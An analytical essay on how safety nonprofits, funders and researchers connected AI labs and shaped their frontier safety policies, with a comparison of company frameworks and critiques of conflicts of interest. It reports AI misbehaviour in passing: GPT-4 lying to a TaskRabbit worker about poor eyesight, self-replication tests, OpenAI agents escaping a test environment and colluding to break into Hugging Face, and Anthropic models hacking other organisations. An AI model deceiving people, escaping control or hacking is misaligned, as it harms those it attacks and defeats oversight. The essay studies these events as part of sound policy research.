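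Madry's own explanation of his later career is a useful check on this. He had run OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team, and when he left the company in May 2026 he said he wanted to work on how AI could transform the economy. On 19 October he announced that he was returning to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked him to help with questions about the pace and implications of progress. La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) quotes his explanation that making AI more useful had seemed the most important thing when he left, but that AI had since entered a different regime of progress. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he returned weeks after OpenAI gave its Astra model a critical rating for cybersecurity, the first time any of its models had reached that level. Between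 May and October, safety thus went from his second priority to his first, and the reason he gave was that the models had changed.

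## How did safety nonprofits and their funders connect the labs?

Only one of the ten people who led the companies' testing teams had clearly come from an organisation that studies extinction. If the safety movement's nonprofits shaped company rules, they mostly did so in other ways. Some of their staff took company jobs working on the rules. Nonprofits also tested the models and proposed what safety policies should look like. Their largest funder gave OpenAI money and took a seat on its board. Fellowships trained researchers whom the companies could hire. Other people came to the companies through think tanks and government.

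### Two people who changed employers

Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" reporting to Jared Kaplan. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he was working on the RSP, and the company confirmed this. Between leading Open Philanthropy and joining Anthropic, he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He wrote there about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as the RSP, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, so he was making the public case for this kind of policy before Anthropic hired him to work on one.

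Karnofsky easily passes the first of the five checks, because Open Philanthropy put biosecurity at the top of its ranking of global catastrophic risks in 2015, when he was helping to run it. He fails on timing, because the RSP was 16 months old when he arrived and already had a threshold for biological weapons. His hiring can at most explain later revisions. His job is also a poor measure of his influence. He had shared a house with the chief executive and married the president, so he could make his views known to the company's leaders without working there, and no public document would record what he told them.

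Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, followed him from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the principles that govern Claude's behavior. At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith had led the worldview investigations team, which examined the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes, especially those about AI. In a long post about the move, he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence given what is known today.

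He went anyway, mostly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He thinks the company is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading developer can do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks a person can do good inside a harmful institution, so his decision does not depend on being right about Anthropic.

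Carlsmith considers the objections, including some that apply to the whole network. Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, which encourages groupthink and makes them reluctant to criticise the company. He calls this a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it. An employee may also lose the freedom to speak, so he negotiated terms in advance. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Salary and shares could distort his judgement, and he says only that he will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.

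He expected to be substantially more worried about AI with the wrong goals than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. He is a good example of a believer in AI risk who joined a company, though he works on the model's character and did not bring a worry about pathogens or hacking.

### From testing models to reviewing the companies

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started ARC Evals in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after he also left OpenAI. The project became independent at the end of 2023 and took the name METR. Its first well-known tests, run on GPT-4 and Claude before their release, checked whether a model that could run code and had a little money could copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and keep going. Neither model could. In one episode, GPT-4, with some help from a researcher, got a worker on the odd-job website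 TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA after falsely claiming to have poor eyesight.

In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes described how testers design such tests. They first ask what an escaped model would have to do, which might include finding a criminal group willing to rent it servers while a government tries to prevent this. Then they look for a task that they can program and repeat. The task is always less realistic, partly because researchers cannot let a model commit real crimes, so a pass or a failure is indirect evidence about the danger.

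The early arrangements were also loose. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* repeats a caveat from the GPT-4 work that, to make a reliable judgement, testers would need to test the final version of the model and be able to adapt it themselves, neither of which they could do. METR described its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal agreements that guaranteed access. It also corrected the belief that an outside auditor was watching the companies in 2023.

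METR probably influenced company policy more through a proposal than through these tests. It prototyped the idea that a company should increase its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. METR's *Careers* says that most major AI developers have now adopted such policies, though a recruitment page is not a neutral source. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals in the first RSP, and OpenAI acknowledged RSPs in its own framework three months later, so published documents trace the idea from the nonprofit to at least two companies.

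Its staff have since worked on standards for biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including what the tests contain, how staff ran them and how the results affected decisions. Six of its eight authors worked at METR, SecureBio or the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Allan Dafoe once directed. SecureBio also designed the virology test that Anthropic cited when it tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

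From 2025 METR also reviewed the companies' own arguments. That October it assessed Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from its Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared unredacted drafts of its report. A review the following May was much more critical. It covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and framing, among other problems, and that Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer when summarising the survey.

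In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a 91-page investigation on 26 August. Five weeks later, METR's president described the attack to a Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In September, Anthropic asked METR to spend eight weeks on four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

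Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR would get access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for narrow redactions, such as customer data. METR can then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio has a lower tier of access, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

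### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

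In its conflict of interest policy, Open Philanthropy distinguishes one-off conflicts, such as a grantee paying for a trip, from continuing ones that arise from personal relationships. The OpenAI grant is obviously a continuing conflict. Because Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships, outsiders could discount its judgement, but they could not tell whether a funder without those friendships would have chosen the same company.

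Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board seems to have had little effect on the company's approach to biological or cyber risk. He left the board in 2021, after his future colleagues at Anthropic had left OpenAI, and the company published its Preparedness Framework more than two years later. There is no public evidence that he pressed the company for rules about pathogens. The connection to Open Philanthropy partly continued through Helen Toner, who had worked there and joined the board in 2021.

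Open Philanthropy's grants to specialists are more likely to have influenced the companies' work on biology. It gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, Politico reported that December, and it has also supported SecureBio. RAND ran the early uplift experiment in which Gryphon took part. It is unclear from the total which studies the grants funded, and RAND had other sources of income. Still, some of the research that companies used came from institutions with the same funder.

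The grants have since grown. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) granted more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Federal agencies have little interest in funding AI alignment research, so nonprofits that want to do it have few other places to apply.

### Training the people whom companies hire

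The best-known fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people starting research careers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. A small group of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS and similar programmes.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Just under half replied, and nearly four in five of those were working on AI alignment or control. Former fellows who had left the field had less reason to answer. The true share would be a little over a third if no non-respondents worked in safety, and about nine tenths if all of them did. Even the lower figure is high for a short course. But people who compete for a place on a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, so the survey cannot show how many would have entered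 the field without MATS.

The careers service 80,000 Hours persuades people to consider the field in the first place. It also shares staff with the organisations it recommends, and METR has hired former employees of 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another funder in the movement.

The companies also influence the nonprofits. Many young researchers have recently taken up interpretability, the field that Chris Olah helped to establish. In remarks quoted by Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, a company's preferences help shape what people study before they apply to work there.

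### Through Washington and back

Jason Matheny's career is the clearest example of the route through government. He ran a research agency for the American intelligence services before founding Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He moved to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. In 2023 he testified to the Senate on AI and biology and joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

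Christiano also joined the trust from the Alignment Research Center, then left the trust in 2024 to become head of safety at the American government's AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Page Hedley moved in the opposite direction, from advising OpenAI on policy and ethics to running Guidelight, a nonprofit that sets standards for AI companies. He has also worked at CSET and Longview. METR has government ties too. Britain's AI Security Institute is both a partner and a donor, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help.

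In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that the fellows would steer Congress toward concerns about distant catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain companies now. In December he reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including requirements for companies to report on their most powerful models.

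Politico established who paid whom and where the fellows worked. It is much harder to show that a fellow changed the wording of a bill, or that a bill changed a company's rules. The RSP and OpenAI's October announcement of its Preparedness team both came before the executive order, so influence through government explains little about how the first policies began. The exception is Matheny's testimony, which gave Amodei an outside authority to cite alongside his own company's results.

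### The case against the network

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher preparing a longer study of these relationships, gives the most careful version of the criticism. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that published an open letter about how evaluators should work inside companies. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities create organisations which call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among all of them. He compares this to an oil industry in which a charity with shares in BP and Shell paid for the research and the charity's former staff inspected the refineries. Few people, he says, would call those inspectors independent.

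This argument holds even if everyone in the circle is sincere and competent, because one small group still pays for the research, writes the tests, drafts the standards, trains the recruits and staffs both the companies and their inspectors. If the group has overlooked or exaggerated a danger, nobody involved is well placed to notice. Bak-Coleman also criticizes METR by citing METR's own conflict of interest policy, whose test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

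Louder attacks began in September 2026, two days after Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies. Bass (2026), a Substack writer, said in a thread on X that METR depended on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock that Dustin Moskovitz had given to his foundation. He argued that good news for Anthropic makes the foundation richer, and that the foundation then pays for more evaluators and more journalism about AI disaster, which make Anthropic look important. Bass concluded that METR was on the company's payroll. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) relied on personal ties that the New York Post had collected. In the Washington Examiner, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) made the charge about journalism.

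The Stanford Review, a student publication, went furthest, alleging a premeditated campaign. It linked people with histories in effective altruism to the Hugging Face investigation, an open letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Much of its evidence is thin. Having an account on the movement's forum shows little more than an interest. The Review finds it suspicious that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, but people who plan to resign publicly often speak to a reporter first. It also says that more than 1,200 agents colluded in the Hugging Face attack, but METR counted about 1,200 on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

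METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that their employees make or direct. It also undertakes to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes argues that METR must pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff, because judging a company's safety case requires people who understand frontier research, and those people could work for the companies instead. This argument implies that the movement of staff between METR and the companies results partly from METR's need for expertise.

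### Checking the ties

| Disputed tie | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | No cash. METR accepts free use of models from companies whose work it assesses |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR | Unproven. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor his foundation among its donors, but its list is not complete |
| METR's parent took Moskovitz's money | True. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center in 2022 |
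| Christiano lived with Dario Amodei | True. Open Philanthropy disclosed it in 2017 |
| Investigators of the Hugging Face attack came from the network | True of Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving and married to Christiano. METR lists her on its staff |
| An Anthropic investor supports METR | True. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn |

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* traces Bass's $7 billion figure to Forbes, which estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% is about $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is roughly the maximum. Moskovitz confirms that the shares are in his foundation, Good Ventures, and says he gains nothing personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation.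 Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists assets of $10.1 billion but does not name Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the stock makes up most of the portfolio.

Tallinn is a better example for the critics than Moskovitz. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, and METR acknowledges support from a fund he backs. METR's rule excludes donations from employees of AI companies but apparently not from their investors. Employees' money may also reach METR through the pooled funds it accepts money from, because an Anthropic employee who gives to such a fund does not choose where the money goes.

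Some critics say that METR frightens the public about AI, and others that it gives Anthropic flattering reviews. Bass reconciles these accusations by saying that the network sells both the problem and the solution, but this theory is very hard to test because harsh and kind reports would both confirm it. METR found serious faults in Anthropic's argument in May 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises a later METR verdict as questioning the company's method while affirming that risk was low. That verdict could have come from a captured reviewer or from an honest one who thought the conclusion right but the reasoning poor.

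METR's dependence on Anthropic for access matters more than these financial links. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops, offices and tools, and Anthropic decided to grant that access. Evaluators that rely on fees would face a different problem, because a company that pays them can take its business elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) nevertheless argues that evaluators deserve fair payment for their work, as in older industries. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for this work. Public money is the obvious alternative, and METR already gets some from Britain.

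### What shared expertise leaves unexplained

Much of the network's apparent influence could come from experts who reached similar views independently. Biodefence specialists worried about engineered disease before Open Philanthropy first funded them. A company that wanted to test its chatbot's knowledge of virology would have hired a firm like Gryphon Scientific regardless of whom its founders knew, and a company worried about hackers would have hired security consultants.

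When Christiano's and Barnes's group examined GPT-4 in early 2023, it started with whether the model could rent a server and copy itself, at a time when models could barely complete a long task of any kind. A security firm would probably have started with hacking. The group's question came from the fear of a machine escaping control, and few people outside the network were asking it. Yet the ability to survive and replicate became one of two triggers for stricter safeguards in Anthropic's first policy, and one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's, under a team leader with no background in the movement. This and the adoption of safeguards tied to thresholds are the strongest evidence that the network carried particular ideas into company rules.

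The network's contribution is harder to isolate in biology and hacking, partly because the network now produces some of the expertise in those fields through CSET, RAND and the fellowships. When specialists from those institutions agree with a company's safety staff, this is independent agreement only if they would have held the same view without the network's funding. Rocco Casagrande's evidence from Gryphon is more useful here than another report from within the network, although his firm was working for the companies.

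## Did companies without such founders adopt the same priorities?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had founders, employees or outside testers who had worried about extinction for years. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are older and much larger businesses. Two of their founders worried about AI, but neither was in charge when his company wrote its rules. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, left Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. Bill Gates said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, and he signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but he had left Microsoft's board in 2020. The claim that safety-focused founders and researchers brought these priorities into AI companies would look much weaker if Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had written similar rules at about the same time as the other three, before anyone asked them to.

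The fullest comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covered only three companies when it was first published in August 2024 and was updated in December 2025. METR has an interest in the subject because it proposed this kind of policy, but it quotes the policies at length, so readers can check its summaries. The table follows METR's survey except for Meta and xAI, which rewrote their policies in 2026. Anthropic's entry describes its policy before a February 2026 rewrite.

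| Company | First version | Risks covered | What a crossed threshold requires | Earlier record on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN; automated AI research; cyber, as a subject for further study | Stronger safeguards; failing those, Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights | Yes, several founders |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI that improves itself | At "high", safeguards before release; at "critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Some staff, but not the first head of Preparedness |
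| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Safeguards that DeepMind judges sufficient | Yes, Allan Dafoe |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyber; chemistry and biology; from 2026, loss of control | In 2025, no release at "high" and a stop to development at "critical"; in 2026, safeguards that Meta has validated | A co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, who left in 2008 |
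| Microsoft | By March 2025 | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "medium"; failing those, a pause | A co-founder, Bill Gates, who left the board in 2020 |
| Amazon | By March 2025 | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | No release until safeguards work, but no promise to stop development | None known |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; from 2026, manipulation | xAI goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | Yes, Elon Musk and an adviser, Dan Hendrycks |

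METR's list of twelve companies includes no Chinese developer. Zhipu.ai, a Beijing company, promised in May 2024 to publish a policy, but METR's list still did not include one 19 months later. METR may have missed a document available only in Chinese.

### What governments had asked for

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). In the full text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to test whether new models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with hacking, or copy themselves. They also promised to examine what happens when a model controls other systems, and to look for social harms such as bias. These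 promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on sale, and did not require any particular response if a test went badly.

In autumn 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, its ministers asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", which meant deciding in advance how to manage risk as models improve. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* presented this as a new framework that several companies were already using. The name was close to "responsible scaling", the term METR and Anthropic already used. In its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was heartened by the government's support and wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

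The decisive request came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments did not require companies to cover any particular risks, and they do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

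| Date | Outside demand | Company policies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments by seven companies | None yet |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join them | Anthropic |
| October 2023 | Companies answer Britain's request | None |
| December 2023 | None | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Google DeepMind, just before the summit |
| February 2025 | Deadline, at the Paris summit | Meta on 3 February, xAI's draft on 10 February; Microsoft and Amazon by March |

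In July 2023, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon promised to test whether their models could help with pathogens or hacking. They took about a year and a half to say publicly what they would do if a test found that a model could, and did so around the deadline governments had set. All the companies that published thresholds before the Seoul pledge had some connection to people who already worried about extreme risks from AI.

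Those three companies also had some of the most capable models in 2023, so they had reason to expect dangerous abilities first. This is a serious alternative explanation for why they published policies first. It explains less well why the Emirati company G42 and the South Korean company Naver, neither of them a leader in the field, later published policies too. Both had signed the Seoul commitments.

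Government pressure had limits as well. A voluntary pledge was enough to get Amazon to publish a document, but six of the original 16 signatories are missing from METR's list for December 2025: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai.

### Who copied whom

METR found that the policies most often cover AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that automates AI research. Eleven of the twelve companies cover chemical or biological weapons in some form. The White House list could explain why the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed it.

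Concern about automated AI research is harder to trace to the White House, because the July 2023 commitments did not mention it. OpenAI included it in its first policy that December, and Anthropic set a threshold for it in October 2024. Microsoft and Amazon then adopted it. Amazon reasoned that a model able to replace human researchers could speed up the creation of other models that help with weapons and hacking. Amazon might have reached that idea unaided, but people who worried about superintelligence had long been familiar with it. By then the American government had also raised it in a national security memorandum that METR cites, so Amazon may have taken it from officials.

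The wording of the policies is better evidence of copying. Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical and requires safeguards that keep the risk at medium, as OpenAI's 2023 framework did. Microsoft was OpenAI's closest commercial partner, so it had good reason to know that document well. Meta's 2026 policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, limits its list to harms that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI had adopted almost the same criteria in April 2025. The resemblance doesn't show which company thought of the criteria first.

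The clearest borrowing is at xAI. In its June 2026 policy, xAI (2026) credits its terminology to a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and its description of loss of control matches the code. But its definition of CBRN risk, which includes the phrase "development, preparation, and/or execution", closely matches DeepMind's framework rather than the code, as does its definition of harmful manipulation. Six months earlier, xAI (2025) had also cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a source of good practice.

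Ideas can also travel between companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging agreement on a core biosafety threshold, reached through discussions among member companies and outside biosafety experts. A month later, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reported a similar consensus on CBRN and advanced cyber threats. Both came after the main American companies had published their first policies, so they are better evidence that the companies agreed than of how they came to agree.

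Governments might not have produced the same list without these founders, because their own lists were wider. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, named fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition in its opening section as dangers alongside threats to national security. The White House commitments of that July also listed bias alongside biology and hacking. Bias was almost absent from the companies' frontier policies. Only Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA included illegal discrimination among their risks.

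Cohere is an exception. It signed the same pledge as the other companies and was just as free to choose its risks, but it chose malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code, all of which a business customer might encounter. A sensible company asked about "severe risks" could therefore write a quite different list from Anthropic's. The other companies may have left bias out because they dealt with it in other documents. Meta, for example, says that its framework sits alongside wider rules for other risks. But people at METR and Anthropic were the first to choose which risks belong in a document about thresholds and halts.

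The idea of thresholds spread mainly through governments, but they did not invent it. Biology and cyberattack are different, because security officials already cared about both. An official list would very probably have included them, and probably other things too.

### The case that the rules suit incumbents

The regulatory-strategy account is strongest without the claim that anyone is lying. Anthropic's founders could sincerely fear bioweapons, and their company could still profit if the law required all AI companies to guard against them.

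Testing whether a model can help with weapons takes specialists, controlled trials and strong security, and it costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If it costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Any rule that imposes a large fixed cost favours the biggest firms, and firms that have already paid for the work gain a further advantage.

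The effect on open models is even greater. A company that sells access to a model can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers, but it loses these controls if it publishes the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing. A law requiring filters on any model able to help with pathogens would therefore effectively ban publishing that model's weights. Open models are often cheap or free, and they compete directly with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. A rule against biased output would burden both kinds of company, but a biology rule would fall hardest on the companies that publish these cheaper models.

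The list also leaves out harms related to jobs, privacy and discrimination. Rules about these would cost incumbents money today because they would apply to products already on sale. A catastrophic-risk rule costs much less until a model crosses a threshold, and under a voluntary policy the company sets that threshold and judges whether its own models have crossed it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge more bluntly on 14 October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that, in his view, was hurting startups. The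 columnist Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the frustration had been building for months.

Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark's essay about machines that people don't understand and Sacks's complaint about state laws have little to do with why Anthropic wrote rules on biology in 2023.

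Anthropic's reply was conciliatory. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei said in a statement, quoted in Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar*, that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties all wanted powerful AI to benefit Americans and the United States to keep its lead. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a technology investor, also defended the company. These replies and Hoffman's defense don't answer the economic argument, since a company can agree with the president about China and still benefit from a rule that hurts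 its competitors.

Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted rules for its rivals, as its lobbying record shows, and the company had never hidden it. It pushed for the White House commitments, Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory testing, and the company told the British government that every frontier developer should have a scaling policy. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that became law that month. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

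Sacks's complaint about startups does not fit SB 53 well. The law requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, so the requirement covers Anthropic but not a new competitor. It also does not forbid anyone from publishing model weights. The complaint would be stronger against Amodei's 2023 request for mandatory testing before release, because he asked for it to cover all new models.

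The main weakness of the regulatory account is timing. It can explain why a company would advertise a fear or lobby about it, but the founders were writing about AI accidents and malicious use years before they had a business to protect. It also doesn't explain DeepMind's policy, which allows the company to publish a dangerous model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. An incumbent trying to shut out open models would be unlikely to adopt such a policy.

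### Meta's two policies

Meta is the best test of the regulatory account because it had the most to lose from rules against open models. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said he wanted to make human-level AI openly available. If the biology and cyber list served only to hurt open developers, one would expect Meta to have refused it or chosen a different one.

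Meta (2025) instead adopted biology and cyber as its only two areas. It said it would not release a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that "uniquely" made a catastrophic attack possible. It also listed automated fraud on a huge scale, which no other large company had listed, including scams in which criminals befriend a victim for weeks before stealing from them. Meta probably included this danger because such scams happen on its own social networks.

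Meta's commercial interest shows in the wording of its framework. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. On one reading, Meta could continue with a dangerous model if someone else's model was equally dangerous. Anthropic had ruled out that excuse in its 2023 policy. The advocacy group also criticised Meta for covering only misuse by people when experts expected AI systems to act increasingly on their own.

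On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from an expensive new research group, and kept its design and code private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a change from the company's open strategy. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced what the company called a more rigorous framework.

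Meta's new policy is stricter about what counts as dangerous but looser about how the company must respond. It covers loss of control, and in most places it replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". It also replaces the 2025 policy's "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations", and at the critical level Meta promises extra protection for the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company that keeps its weights private can use filters and monitoring, so safeguards became a realistic alternative to withholding the model. The change suited Meta's new business, though the company kept open release as an option.

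### Why the comparison is not clean

A fair comparison needs companies and governments that the safety movement had not reached, and few remained by 2025. The UK government's 2023 guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, acknowledges collaboration with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society groups. In the United States, RAND, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, reportedly helped to draft the executive order. METR's *Published company policies* offers companies sample frameworks and help with writing their own. If Amazon or Microsoft followed a government's advice, it may have been indirectly following the movement's.

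These companies also hired people who had already worked on or written about the dangers of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2024, had co-founded DeepMind and written a book about the dangers of AI and engineered biology. He joined before Microsoft published its policy, though there is no public evidence that he worked on it. By 2026 Meta no longer lacked such people. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer when it rewrote its framework, had co-written a strategy paper on superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks in March 2025. Summer Yue, the contact for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), had worked with Hendrycks on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

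xAI can't serve as an example of a company without safety-focused founders or researchers, because Hendrycks advised it. He founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which Amodei and Gates signed. When Musk launched xAI that July, he made Hendrycks its safety adviser, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Musk had also committed $10 million to research on AI risk in 2015. On paper, xAI's leaders believed in existential risk as strongly as those of any company except perhaps Anthropic.

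xAI was nevertheless among the last large American developers to publish a finished policy. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, the company promised stronger safeguards to keep its models from helping with CBRN and cyber weapons. The final version, xAI (2025), followed in August. xAI would release a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on biology and chemistry, in a test developed with SecureBio. For loss of control, the model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test that Hendrycks and Yue had worked on. For cyberattack, xAI relied on training its models to refuse, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional.

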